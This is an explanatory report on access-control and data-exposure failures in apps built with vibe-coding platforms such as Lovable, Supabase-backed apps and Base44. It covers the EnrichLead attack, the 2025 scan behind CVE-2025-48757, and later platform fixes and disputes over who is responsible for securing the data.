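# Security failures in apps built by non-programmers on vibe-coding platforms

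## How these apps protect data, and how one founder's app failed in March 2025

Vibe coding is the practice of having an AI write software from plain-language requests and publishing it without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025, and Collins English Dictionary named it word of the year that November. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the practice, uses a distinction that the software developer Simon Willison drew in March 2025 between vibe coding and other uses of AI to write code. A vibe coder judges the program by running it, while someone who has reviewed, tested and understood the AI's code is using the AI as a typing assistant.

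Many people who cannot program now make software on vibe-coding platforms, services such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt and Base44 that write an app from prompts and put it online. The app's owner can see that the pages load and that customers can sign up, but cannot tell from the screen whether a stranger can read the customers' records. In 2025, it turned out that strangers could read them in many of these apps because of failures in access control, the rules that decide which user may read or change which data.

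### Browser and server

A web app usually has two parts. One runs on a server, a computer controlled by the app's owner or a company the owner pays. The other, the front end, is code that the visitor's browser downloads when the page opens and runs on the visitor's own machine. The two parts exchange data through endpoints, which are web addresses where a program can request or send data.

Visitors can use a browser's developer tools to view the code a page has downloaded and edit it while it runs. They can also bypass the page and send requests to the endpoints from another program. A rule enforced only in the browser therefore cannot keep them out. Such checks are still useful for convenience, for example to tell a user that a password is too short before the form is submitted. Visitors cannot change the code on a server, which looks up who sent each request and what that person may see,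 then returns the data or refuses.

The division between front end and server also applies to API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests so that the service receiving them can identify which account to charge or which permissions apply. Many API keys are secret and must stay on a server, because anyone who has one can spend the owner's money or bypass access control. If a secret key is anywhere in the front-end code, every visitor gets a copy.

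### EnrichLead

A non-technical founder known online as Leo Jr. sold a sales-lead product called EnrichLead and posted about it as he built it. Michels and colleagues cite a March 2025 post on X in which he advertised that he had made it "with Cursor, zero hand written code". His posts attracted followers and customers, but also people who wanted to break into the app.

Channing Allen, co-founder of a website for people who run small online businesses, covered the attack as it happened in Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem*. He quoted an early warning from the founder that someone was looking for vulnerabilities in the app, "clearly with no good intentions". The attempts multiplied and began to succeed. "Guys, I'm under attack," the founder wrote, adding that he was not technical and so needed longer than usual to work out what was happening. By then users had bypassed the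 subscription, API keys had hit their usage limits, and the database contained corrupted data. Two months later, Albergotti (2025) quoted the message in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, for the news site Semafor. Based on the founder's own posts, Michels and colleagues estimate that the product was overrun less than forty-eight hours after the boast. The founder shut EnrichLead down within hours of Allen's article going up.

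Cursor, the tool he used, is a code editor rather than a hosted platform. It builds on Visual Studio Code and shows the code on the left and the AI chat on the right, according to *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), which surveyed four such tools. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, does not want the product associated with vibe coding, which he defines as closing your eyes and not looking at the code, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (2025). But users can still ignore the code Cursor displays, and a founder who cannot program would have gained little by trying to read it. EnrichLead is therefore good evidence about the risk of publishing unread code, but not about the safeguards of Lovable or its competitors, since Leo Jr. did not use them.

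Indie Hackers reported that the API keys were in the codebase, where users could easily reach them, and Michels and colleagues place them in the front end. The exhausted usage limits suggest that at least some were secret keys for outside services that charged the founder for each request. In a server-side design, a customer's browser would have sent its request to EnrichLead's own server. The server would have checked that the customer had an account and had not used up an allowance, then called the outside service with the key and returned the result, so the customer would never have received the key. Without an allowance, a customer could still have run up the founder's bill through the server, even without the key.

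Allen advised moving keys into environment variables, settings that a program reads as it runs, so that the keys need not appear in the code. This works as long as the program runs on a server. If the tool that builds the front end copies a key into the code that browsers download, the key is still public.

Allen treats EnrichLead's paywall as one built with CSS, the language that sets how a page looks. This kind of paywall sends the paid content to every visitor, along with a styling rule that tells the browser not to display it. A visitor who removes the rule can see the content. A server-side paywall checks the subscription before sending the content, so visitors who have not paid never receive it.

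Allen said as much, but he thought a server might be too complicated for a non-technical founder. He offered what he called a middle-ground approach, a prompt asking Cursor for a paywall that runs entirely in the browser. The content would stay hidden until the visitor clicked a subscribe button, which would set a marker in the browser's storage. The text would be encoded to make it hard to read in the page source, and the page would make developer tools somewhat harder to use.

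This stopgap is harder to defeat than a styling rule, but the visitor still controls every part of it. Visitors can set the marker themselves by editing their browser's storage, and nothing in the design confirms that they paid. Base64, the encoding named in the prompt, writes data in plain characters and uses no secret, so anyone can reverse it. Heavier scrambling would help little, because the page has to include the means of unscrambling the text for subscribers. The code that resists developer tools also runs in the browser, where a visitor can switch it off.

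A reader objected in the comments that this was a terrible idea and that the article should recommend only a server-side paywall. Allen replied that many vibe coders lack both security skills and access to experts, at least early on, so rejecting all stopgaps would leave them with nothing. He had already called the measures flimsy in the article: "At best, they're ways to buy yourself more time", either to find an engineer or to wait for AI tools to get better at security. The reader answered that he did not object to stopgaps in general, but worried that founders would mistake this one for a reasonable compromise. He suggested that they cut corners at first and pay for security help once the product earned money and began to attract attackers.

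Allen's defence has some merit for a paywall, where the founder who chose the weak protection bears the loss. It does not extend to customers' records, because the loss falls on people who had no say in that choice and probably do not know anyone made it. The reader's timetable is also hard to reconcile with the case that prompted the article, in which attackers needed two days, by the founder's own account.

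In Leo Jr.'s defence, Allen also said that attackers go after anyone conspicuous. They had also targeted Marc Lou and Pieter Levels, two well-known builders of small online products. But Leo Jr. did not understand how his own product worked, so he could neither see the security holes beforehand nor close them quickly under attack.

The reported damage fell mainly on EnrichLead's owner, who faced usage charges, people using the app without paying, and a corrupted database. Neither Indie Hackers nor Michels and colleagues explain how outsiders were able to write to that database. How outsiders can reach the database is much better documented for apps made with Lovable.

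### When the browser queries the database directly

Albergotti explains that Lovable gives users an easy way to connect an app to Supabase, a hosted database service, and does not build databases itself. Matt Palmer, who publicly disclosed the weakness of many such apps in May 2025, writes in *CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's front ends send requests from the browser straight to the database and rely exclusively on row-level security (RLS) to keep its contents private and intact. RLS is a feature of Postgres, the database software underneath Supabase, that controls row by row what each requester may read or change.

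Security engineers have long preferred to put a server between users and the database. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the best practice is for the application to work out what each user may see and fetch it for them. Albergotti compares this to delivering people's mail to their homes instead of letting them into the post office and trying to stop them from taking their neighbours' letters. This method is safer but can use a lot of computing power. When Stamos was chief security officer at Facebook, access control used more than anything else. Stamos accepts that direct access to the database can be done correctly, but calls the odds of that "extremely low".

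Supabase considers the same feature a strength. Because the row-level security (RLS) rules sit inside the database, they still apply when someone reaches the data through another company's tools. Supabase's developer guide, *Row Level Security*, calls this "defense in depth". The term normally means having several barriers in case one fails, but an app that relies on RLS alone has only one.

The browser identifies itself to Supabase with the anon key, which Supabase now calls the publishable key. It shows that a request comes from the app, but not which user sent it. An older Supabase tutorial, *Part Two*, confirms that a visitor could take the key from the page's code. This is by design, and the RLS rules have to protect the data. Makerkit's *Supabase RLS Best Practices* warns that without RLS, anyone with the anon key can read or change all the data in the part of the database that the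 app exposes. Supabase also issues secret keys that bypass RLS, and those belong on a server. A founder who finds a key in the front end therefore needs to know which kind it is, because the anon key is safe there if the RLS rules are correct, but a secret key would let any visitor bypass them.

Postgres makes two checks on each request. It checks grants, which determine whether a role, or class of requesters, may read, add, change or delete anything in a table at all. Supabase gives requests from browsers the role `anon` if the visitor has not signed in and `authenticated` if they have. On many projects, both roles automatically receive all four permissions on every new table, though Supabase has begun to move away from this. The other check is RLS, which applies rules called policies, such as one that lets users read only rows carrying their own user ID. Supabase suggests thinking of a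 policy as a condition that the database adds to every query.

Suppose a note-taking app keeps its notes in a table with three rows. Ana owns rows 1 and 2, and Ben owns row 3. Both roles have permission to read the table, and the policies below apply to both.

| Setting | Anonymous visitor can read | Ana, signed in, can read | Ben, signed in, can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | Rows 1, 2 and 3 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 |
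| RLS on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RLS on, policy always true | Rows 1, 2 and 3 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 |
| RLS on, user ID must match owner | Nothing | Rows 1 and 2 | Row 3 |

With RLS off, only the grants limit access. If they include the usual permission to write, an anonymous visitor can also change or delete all three notes. Ana may never notice the problem, because the page's code requests only her notes and her screen correctly shows two. But that filter runs in the browser, so a stranger can send the same request without it.

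Switching RLS on without a policy closes the table to everyone, including Ana. Her list goes blank, usually with no error message. If the owner then asks the AI to bring the notes back, it may write a policy that is always true, `using ( true )`, which refills the list but opens the table to everyone. Such a policy is right for public material, such as announcements. If it covers only reading, strangers cannot change the notes, as they could with RLS off, but they can still read them. Restricting the policy to signed-in users helps little if anyone can open an account.

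The app needs the last setting. The database compares the signed-in user's ID with the owner recorded in each row and returns the rows that match. An anonymous visitor has no user ID, so no row matches. RLS is on in three of the four settings, but one of those three makes every note public, so an app can have RLS on and still expose its data.

Even a policy that matches users to owners covers only the operation it names. Supabase recommends separate policies for reading, adding, changing and deleting, because a single policy for all four makes it hard to see which operation a rule was written for. A well-written rule for changes checks the row both before and after the change, so Ben cannot edit Ana's notes or reassign his own note to her. Supabase also warns that a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, ignores the policies of the tables beneath it by default, and that a policy can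 fail if it trusts profile data that users can edit. If a rule lets in anyone whose profile is marked "administrator", and users can edit that mark, they can give themselves access even though the check runs in the database. Supabase tells developers to write tests that attempt each operation as an anonymous visitor, as the owner and as another user, and says that until those tests pass, developers do not know whether their policies work as intended.

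Another limit of RLS is that its policies apply to whole rows and cannot hide individual columns. Suppose the same app has a table of profiles, with a username and payment details in each row, and a policy that makes the rows public so that users can find each other. The page may display only the usernames, but the policy also lets any visitor retrieve the payment details from the database. Palmer recommends moving the sensitive columns to a separate table with its own policies, or having a server handle the requests. Postgres can also restrict access to individual columns through grants, which Palmer describes as an advanced feature.

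## The 2025 disclosure that Lovable apps exposed their databases

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer was examining Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. The page sent one of its requests straight from the browser to a Supabase database. When Palmer changed the request to fetch the whole table of users, the database returned every row, including the email addresses of about 500 people who had tried the site.

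In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer describes Linkable as a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained. In his first email to the company, he called it a Lovable marketing site. He also raised the problem in a public reply to Lovable's account on X. He says the company denied the problem, then deleted its posts and took the site down. Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

Palmer first thought the API key in Linkable's front end had caused the leak. He later corrected this, saying the key was the public anon key and the fault was the table's lack of RLS protection. An owner who acted on the first explanation would have replaced the key, but every visitor's browser would have received the new one and the table would have stayed open.

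### The scan of 1,645 apps

Palmer's colleague Kody Low then found that several of Lovable's featured projects returned users' details in the same way. The two went on to check all of Lovable Launched, a showcase for apps made with the platform. They got the list of apps from an endpoint on the showcase, which ran on one of Lovable's own Supabase projects and also lacked RLS.

Their script opened each app's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and repeated each one, changed to request all the data at that endpoint. It did not sign in or visit other pages. By 21 March it had found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of the 1,645 apps, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment and subscription details, and credentials for services such as Google Maps, Google's Gemini models and eBay.

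Palmer published six anonymised examples of these endpoints. Three are tables of users, transactions and subscriptions. The other three are functions, small programs that run on Supabase's servers rather than in the browser, and their names indicate that they return or renew an API key or access token. RLS policies control access to tables, not functions, so an owner could write correct policies and still expose these credentials. Palmer nevertheless attributes all 303 endpoints to inadequate RLS.

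The scan probably missed some faulty apps, because the script would not have detected a fault behind a login, as Palmer points out, or one in a table that the homepage does not use. The count may also include harmless cases. Some tables, such as a price list or a set of published articles, are meant to be public, and Palmer's description of the script includes no step for distinguishing these from private records. The published method therefore cannot establish Albergotti's claim that all 170 apps let anyone see information about their users.

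The apps were not a random sample either. Lovable's description of the showcase, which appears in hunted.space's *Lovable Launched*, presents it as a place for an app to win its first users, and the company opened it with a competition for upvotes. Owners seeking an audience may have taken more care than most, but their apps were also more likely to have accounts and a database to expose. Palmer does not say how many of the 1,645 apps used a database. Unless all of them did, the share with exposed databases was higher than 10.3% among those that did. The showcase also held only a small fraction of the platform's output. Sacra's *Lovable at $17M ARR* estimated that users were creating 25,000 new projects a day in early 2025, so 1,645 apps amount to about an hour and a half of production.

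The 10.3% figure therefore describes one showcase in March 2025, though people still cite it as something broader. A September 2026 social media post collected by the security company Intruder attributes it to "a 2026 scan", and an April 2026 post in the same collection describes the 170 apps as hacked. Palmer and Low found data that strangers could read, but their scan could not show whether anyone else had taken it.

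### Signed in and signed out

Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May. The data had moved to another endpoint, and RLS now appeared to restrict requests from signed-in users. When he removed the part of the request that identifies the user, Supabase treated him as an anonymous visitor and the restrictions disappeared. He could then read the whole table and add to it. He inserted a record with his own email address and the payment status "paid", which bypassed Stripe, the payment processor Linkable used to collect its fee.

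Palmer did not publish Linkable's policies, but RLS appeared to be on. If it was, some policy must have let anonymous visitors access rows without checking whose they were. In the note-taking example, Ana would see her own two notes while signed in and all three after signing out. This can happen when an app has a careful policy for customers and a loose one meant to let people without an account start an order.

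A check that looks only for RLS would pass such a table, and Palmer says the security scan Lovable introduced in April had this limit. The owner could also easily miss the fault, because owners are normally signed in when they test their apps.

Ownership rules alone would not have prevented the forged payment, because a customer who may edit their own row could still mark it as paid. To prevent this, a server has to confirm the payment with Stripe and record the result, and browser requests must have no permission to write to the payment status column.

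### From private report to publication

Palmer emailed the scan results to Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, he writes, never gave a substantive reply. On 14 April an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir, who had found the weakness independently, announced on X that he had "hacked" several sites on Lovable's recommendation page. Albergotti reports that the engineer said it took him 47 minutes to find personal debt amounts, home addresses, API keys and prompts that users had typed.

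That day Palmer and Low sent a formal report to Lovable and Supabase. They cited the engineer's post as evidence that people were already exploiting the weakness, and said they would publish in 45 days. Albergotti attributes this deadline to the US National Vulnerability Database, but Palmer says he and Low set it themselves, following a published guide to coordinated disclosure. Palmer went public on 29 May, 69 days after his first email. In his view, Lovable still had not meaningfully fixed the problem or warned its users.

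Palmer and Low both worked for Replit, whose vibe-coding platform competes with Lovable, so their employer stood to gain from the disclosure. Palmer's statement mentions this only in the emails in its appendix, but Lovable knew it from the opening lines of the first email. Albergotti notes that Replit was trying to keep its users' apps inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an app can do, and calls this "no doubt a big part of its motivation" for criticising other designs.

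Evidence from outside Replit supports the central finding. The Palantir engineer independently reached private data, and Lovable acknowledged in April that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data. On the day of publication, Lovable wrote on X that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". The exact numbers have less support. Albergotti reviewed the report but does not describe repeating the scan, so the 303 endpoints and 170 apps are Palmer and Low's own count. The May retest is also Palmer's alone, although he published anonymised records from it.

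### The CVE record

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, authorises organisations to assign CVE numbers, and many of them are suppliers that assign numbers for their own products. MITRE, a US non-profit, covers products whose suppliers have no such role, and accepts a request from whoever found the flaw if the supplier will not make one. Before publishing an entry, MITRE assesses as far as is practical whether there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, which requires less proof than reproducing the attack. It reserved CVE-2025-48757 on 25 May and published it on 30 May.

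In the CVE record, MITRE describes an insufficient RLS policy in Lovable, up to 15 April 2025, that lets attackers read or write "arbitrary database tables of generated sites" without signing in. Taken literally, this is too broad, because Palmer and Low found the weakness in about a tenth of the apps they scanned, and they tested only reading. The published demonstration of writing comes from Linkable in May.

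MITRE classed the fault as "incorrect authorization", the standard term for software that checks permissions, but incorrectly. The term describes Linkable's fault in May, when the rules blocked signed-in users but not anonymous ones, better than its fault in March, when the table had no rules.

The severity score is 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". It reflects an easy attack that works over the internet and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. MITRE rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the risk of unauthorised changes as low. It also marked the "scope" as changed, which means a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's control. Palmer's advisory lists the scope as unchanged. Changing only that rating lowers the score to 8.2, which counts as "high".

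This choice depends on where the flaw is. The scope has changed if the flaw is in Lovable and the harm falls on customers' databases, but not if each customer's database is the faulty component. Either way, the score measures how severe the flaw is in an app that has it, not how likely a particular Lovable app is to have it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the NVD, has not given the flaw its own severity score, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). In June 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted that a proof-of-concept exploit existed and attackers could automate it, and rated the flaw's technical impact as partial.

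MITRE published the entry without a "disputed" tag and added one nearly three months later, on 21 August 2025, according to the change history kept by the tracking site CVEFeed. At the same time, MITRE added the supplier's reason that each Lovable customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The supplier thus disputes who has to protect the data, without denying that strangers could read it.

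According to older guidance in the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, people define a vulnerability differently, and the program marks an entry as disputed when an authoritative source questions its validity. The tag does not mean that anyone has refuted the report. Disputes are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, counted 120 disputed entries among about 40,000 with a 2025 number, and found that about 85% of disputed entries stay in the catalogue. MITRE says that suppliers may dispute an entry after publication because they had no product security process or because communication broke down. Palmer's complaint that Lovable never answered his email would fit the second reason.

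### One number for many apps

The NVD describes CVE as a list of vulnerabilities in "specific code bases". Someone who runs an affected program can usually check the version and install the fix, but Lovable's customers could not. Each app has its own database and policies, so repairing one app does not protect the others, and a change to the platform does not by itself close tables that are already open. The cut-off date of 15 April 2025 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular app is safe. In his advisory, Palmer listed all versions as affected and none as fixed, and warned that projects created after that date might have the same fault.

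Whether the fault belongs in the catalogue depends largely on what counts as a default. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which took effect about two weeks before the disclosure, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. Lovable's objection that each customer is responsible for how their app protects data is closer to the rule on user changes. Palmer blames the platform's failure to provide secure defaults, and he and Low reported in April that apps might lack adequate policies unless the user asked for them. If so, customers published what the platform gave them without weakening any setting, and the rule on insecure defaults applies.

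That argument is strongest for tables with no RLS, because a platform can close every table by default. A badly written policy, such as Linkable's in May, is harder to call a default setting, because the right policy depends on what the app is for. But if the platform's AI wrote the policy, a customer who could not read it hardly chose it.

The number of CVE entries depends on what counts as the product. The CVE Program tells assigners to give separate CVE numbers to flaws that people can fix independently. The flaws found in the scan alone would need at least 170 numbers if each customer's app is a product, but only one if the product is Lovable. When a product uses another product's feature insecurely although a secure way exists, the number is assigned to the product that misuses the feature, which here is Lovable, not Supabase.

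MITRE's single entry was the more sensible choice. Separate entries would have been little use to anyone but the owners and given attackers a public list of open databases. Under the rules, assigners should also issue a number when they cannot reach a clear decision, so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue. CVE-2025-48757 has served that purpose, and many of the code repositories CVEFeed links to it are tools for checking an app's security.

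Another tag on the entry, "exclusively hosted service", could mislead Lovable customers. The rules required MITRE to apply it because every affected product exists only as a hosted service. Microsoft announced that it would use the same tag to show that customers need take no action (Olson, 2024), which makes sense for a cloud service that Microsoft can repair for everyone at once. A Lovable customer who understood the tag that way might leave their tables open, although Palmer urged owners to review every table.

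The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, still treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but include a warning that such decisions can be complicated and may attract more disputes. Defaults that allow direct exploitation should count as vulnerabilities, while assigners may exclude those that are consistently well documented and widely known. The new rules do not apply to existing entries. The CVE Board has discussed how to handle permanently disputed entries. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives make a final decision, while others saw more value in showing readers both sides. MITRE does the latter in the Lovable entry by printing the company's objection directly after its own description of the flaw.

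## What the platforms changed, and who they say is responsible

Lovable's public position on security changed several times in ten weeks. Palmer says the company first responded to the Linkable report in March 2025 by saying there was no problem. Albergotti describes an April thread on X in which Lovable told users that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread, the company acknowledged the risk of a badly configured database and suggested a "human security review" for apps holding sensitive information. It ended by promising to help keep apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security".

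Customers who knew nothing about security most needed the review, but they were the least likely to realise it because they had just read that the platform would take care of security. Albergotti considers Lovable's promise of secure apps a worse mistake than the vulnerability, because the company left customers to secure the apps themselves.

Lovable also announced a feature that would scan apps for security problems before publication. Palmer dates its release to 24 April, as part of Lovable 2.0. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, criticised Lovable's security on X. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, replied that a small European competitor had overtaken Replit in "making vibe coding secure" and that Replit had copied it four weeks later. On 29 May, when Palmer published his findings, Lovable conceded that it was not yet where it wanted to be.

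### What Lovable's scans check

Palmer writes that the April scan checked only whether an RLS policy existed, while Albergotti gives the slightly different account that it checked whether Supabase's access controls were on. A table with the always-true policy from the note-taking example passes either test but is still open to strangers. A scan can catch this fault only by examining the condition inside the policy, or by sending requests as different users and comparing the results. Palmer says the scan gave owners a false sense of security. An owner who had never heard of RLS would have had little reason to look further after the app passed.

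Lovable now has two scans that check much more. Its November 2026 documentation page, *Security view*, calls them Quick scan and Deep scan. By early December, Lovable was calling them automatic and advanced checks.

| | Quick scan (automatic checks) | Deep scan (advanced checks) |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before each publication | Usually when someone starts it; Enterprise customers can also schedule it |
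| How long it takes | Seconds | Usually 3 to 13 minutes |
| What it looks for | Tables without RLS, policies that let everyone in, unsafe file storage rules, packages with known vulnerabilities, and tools that AI assistants can use without signing in | Mistakes in the app's own code, such as server code that ignores the database's ownership rules, admin actions that check only for a login, exposed keys, and payment flaws |

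The Quick scan became automatic on 1 June 2026. Lovable (2026) said the scan does not analyse an app's code for logic flaws, and recommended a Deep scan before launching publicly or handling sensitive user data. Both scans are free, but owners can publish without running the Deep scan.

The Quick scan can now flag the always-true policy, but someone still has to decide whether the policy is a mistake or the table is meant to be public. Lovable lets an owner dismiss a finding by marking it as intended, which is a hard choice for someone who doesn't know what the policy does. The platform also remembers dismissals to reduce repeated warnings, so one mistaken dismissal may make later warnings less likely.

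Owners can usually publish apps with serious security findings unresolved. If an app uses Lovable's built-in backend and has unresolved critical findings, Lovable shows a dialog that lets the owner send them to the AI to fix or publish anyway. Workspace administrators can block such publications. The block is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces, but other workspaces have to turn it on. A founder working alone therefore gets only a warning by default, despite being less likely than a large company to employ security staff.

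Lovable tells customers that its checks cannot guarantee a secure app or replace a full security review, and adds, "You are still responsible for your app's security." It suggests a professional review for apps that handle sensitive data or critical tasks. Lovable gave much the same advice in April 2025, but has since dropped the near-guarantee that came with it.

Both scans examine an app's code and settings. A penetration test sends requests to the running app, as an attacker would, to confirm which faults a stranger can exploit. Lovable announced a partnership with the security company Aikido to offer these tests in April 2026, as Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty report in *Lovable denies data breach*. Aikido bills for them separately. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a review of the whole codebase that is comparable to the Deep scan but available only to paying users.

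In November 2026 Lovable's head of security, Igor Andriushchenko, commented on suspending apps whose owners leave serious faults unfixed. Unlike a scan alone, suspension would protect an app's users even if its owner had ignored the warnings or lost interest in the project. Lovable would also be protecting data that it says customers are responsible for protecting.

### Supabase's new default

Lovable scans for open tables after the AI has created them, while Supabase has changed the permissions that new tables start with. Apps normally keep their tables in the database's `public` schema. Under the old default settings, automatic grants made every new table there reachable through the Data API, which passes requests from browsers to the database.

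Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that this arrangement dates from a time when a person reviewed each database change and switched on RLS. AI tools now create tables too, often without anyone reviewing them. Under the new default, the Data API cannot reach a new table until someone explicitly grants access.

Supabase began rolling out this default to new projects on 30 May 2026 and set 30 October as the date for extending it to all existing projects. Abbi Labs, which sells security monitoring for AI-built apps, confirmed in November that the October change was in force. The default applies only to tables created after the switch, so an app that was open to strangers on 29 October stayed open unless someone changed its tables' permissions.

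The new default helps most with tables that the web page never needs, such as an internal log, because these now stay closed even if everyone forgets about them. It helps less with tables that the page reads directly. Someone has to grant access to those for the app to work, and after that, what a stranger can read again depends on RLS, which Supabase did not change.

AI tools can also expose a closed table when they try to fix an access error. When an app requests a table without the necessary grant, the Data API returns an error that includes a command to fix it, so that an AI tool can correct its own mistake. In Supabase's example, the command gives read access to anonymous visitors. If the AI runs that command on a table without RLS, the app works again, but strangers can read the table. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the policies as a single unit, and its published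 instructions for AI tools include the grant.

### Faults that no app owner could fix

An owner can, in principle, correct a bad policy or pay someone to do it. In two other cases, the fault was in the platform's own systems.

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a way past the login of private apps on Base44, a platform that the website builder Wix had recently bought. Companies used these apps for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and human resources. Under the strictest setting, only invited users could get in, and they had to log in through single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's accounts. But Base44 had left two endpoints open, one for registering an account and one for confirming its email address, and neither checked whether the app was private. A stranger could create a verified account and get in by supplying the app's ID, which was visible in the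 app's web address and was never meant to be secret.

Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July and confirmed the next day that the fix worked. Wix said it had found no evidence of abuse, and Wiz published its account on 29 July. All the apps shared one login system, so the flaw left every private app equally exposed, including those on the strictest setting. For the same reason, the fix protected them all without any action by customers. Wiz also found that one of the settings labelled "private" still let anyone sign up, by design.

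The other fault came to light on 20 April 2026, when a researcher posting as @weezerOSINT reported that a free Lovable account gave access to material from other people's projects, including source code and users' chats with the AI. In its first reply on X, Lovable (2026) wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach." It blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant. It said that visitors could no longer see chats on public projects, but that the code of those projects was intentionally visible.

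Lovable gave a different explanation in a second statement that day, which CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces. It said it had earlier closed access to these chats, then accidentally reopened it in February while reorganising permissions on its servers. Researchers had reported the problem through HackerOne, which receives and sorts vulnerability reports for companies, but HackerOne's staff closed the reports because they thought the chats were meant to be visible. Lovable said it had reversed the change, and accepted that pointing to documentation had not been enough.

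The second statement undermines the first about the chats. If Lovable had deliberately made them private and then exposed them by mistake, unclear documentation was not the cause. The denial holds only if "breach" means that someone broke into the company's systems. Users whose chats strangers could read may reasonably use the word more broadly.

The source code is harder to judge. In The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026), the researcher describes using the same account to request two projects by one developer. Lovable's server refused access to a project from April 2026 but returned the full code of an older one. The researcher concluded that Lovable had protected new projects and left existing ones exposed for 48 days after the first report on 3 March. But according to The Stack, Lovable had made new projects private by default by December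 2025, so the older project may have kept its public setting.

Even so, Techzine reports that Lovable said users could always set projects to private, but conceded that this option had not been open to everyone in the past. Users without it could not have protected their code, however well they understood the documentation.

### The argument over responsibility

The dispute is harder to settle when the fault is in a customer's own app. Lovable holds that each customer is responsible for protecting their app's data, a position it also took in its objection to the CVE entry. In favour of this position, only the customer knows whether a table holds published articles or private records, and who should be able to read it. The customer also chooses to collect the data and put the app online. Albergotti criticises Lovable but accepts that a platform could reasonably decline responsibility, because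 since the early web liability has fallen on online services and not on the tools used to build them.

Lovable also described the problem as industry-wide when the newspaper Handelsblatt asked it in 2026 about exposed data that the security firm Crissy Field had found (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). But similar faults in competitors' apps do not show that customers are the right people to prevent them.

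Masad objects that customers cannot do what Lovable asks of them. "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs," he told Albergotti, adding that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose sensitive data by accident. Masad runs a competitor, but Supabase has made a similar point about its own product. In a review of its 2025 security changes, Supabase (2026) called RLS powerful but potentially "complex for developers new to the pattern", and many Lovable customers are not developers.

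Replit has since faced a similar complaint. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access reported sensitive company data in publicly accessible apps made with several tools, including Replit and Lovable. Its researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless users changed a setting. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Masad called it "expected behavior" that people could reach public Replit apps. That is true of apps their owners meant to publish, but for owners who did not realise their apps were public, his answer is close to Lovable's. Masad's own 2025 standard would require the platform to make that mistake difficult.

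Stamos thinks the problem starts with letting browsers query the database at all, whoever is responsible for the policies. A visitor with direct access can try any request the Data API allows, not just those an app's server would accept, so the policies have to be right for all of them. He also thinks beginners face a harder task than they did in the 1990s, when attackers were learning alongside defenders. Now, he said, there are "vibe coders going up against hardened North Koreans". A platform that stopped browsers from querying the database directly would have to run more of each app on servers, which costs more, and its AI would have to write the access checks there correctly.

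Albergotti proposes that platforms build apps inside a sandbox that limits the damage the apps can do. An owner who took an app outside the sandbox to run a business would be responsible for the consequences. Albergotti accepts that the sandbox would also restrict what apps can do. The advantage is that customers would know when they became responsible, which Lovable's promises in April 2025 left unclear. The platform would have to be responsible for faults like Base44's inside the sandbox, because the sandbox wouldn't protect users if strangers could get past its login.

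### The exam app of February 2026

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an exam app built with Lovable. He said anyone could view all the user data without logging in, delete accounts, change credit balances, send bulk emails and open students' grade submissions. The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that 18,697 user records were exposed, some belonging to students at US universities. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* describes insecure code, not malware, despite its headline.

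Khan traced the main fault to a reversed access check. "The logic says: if you're a logged-in user, deny access," he wrote. The check also let in visitors who weren't logged in. Opening a single page that relied on it, whether signed in as an ordinary user or signed out, would have revealed the fault.

Lovable replied that every project includes a free security scan before publishing and that developers decide whether to follow its recommendations. Its head of security added that Lovable had not generated all the app's code, did not host the database, and had acted within minutes of receiving a proper report. The scan is a stronger defence for Lovable if it flagged the reversed check in terms a non-programmer could understand. A scan that checked only for missing policies could easily have passed the app. Lovable also has a better defence if its AI did not write the faulty check, although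 Khan thought the error came from AI-generated code that nobody had properly reviewed.

Lovable had also promoted the app on its Discover page, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the app had more than 100,000 views. Lovable could not have inspected every app by hand, but it could have tested the few it recommended to the public, and it had a duty to do so regardless of who wrote the code or hosted the database.

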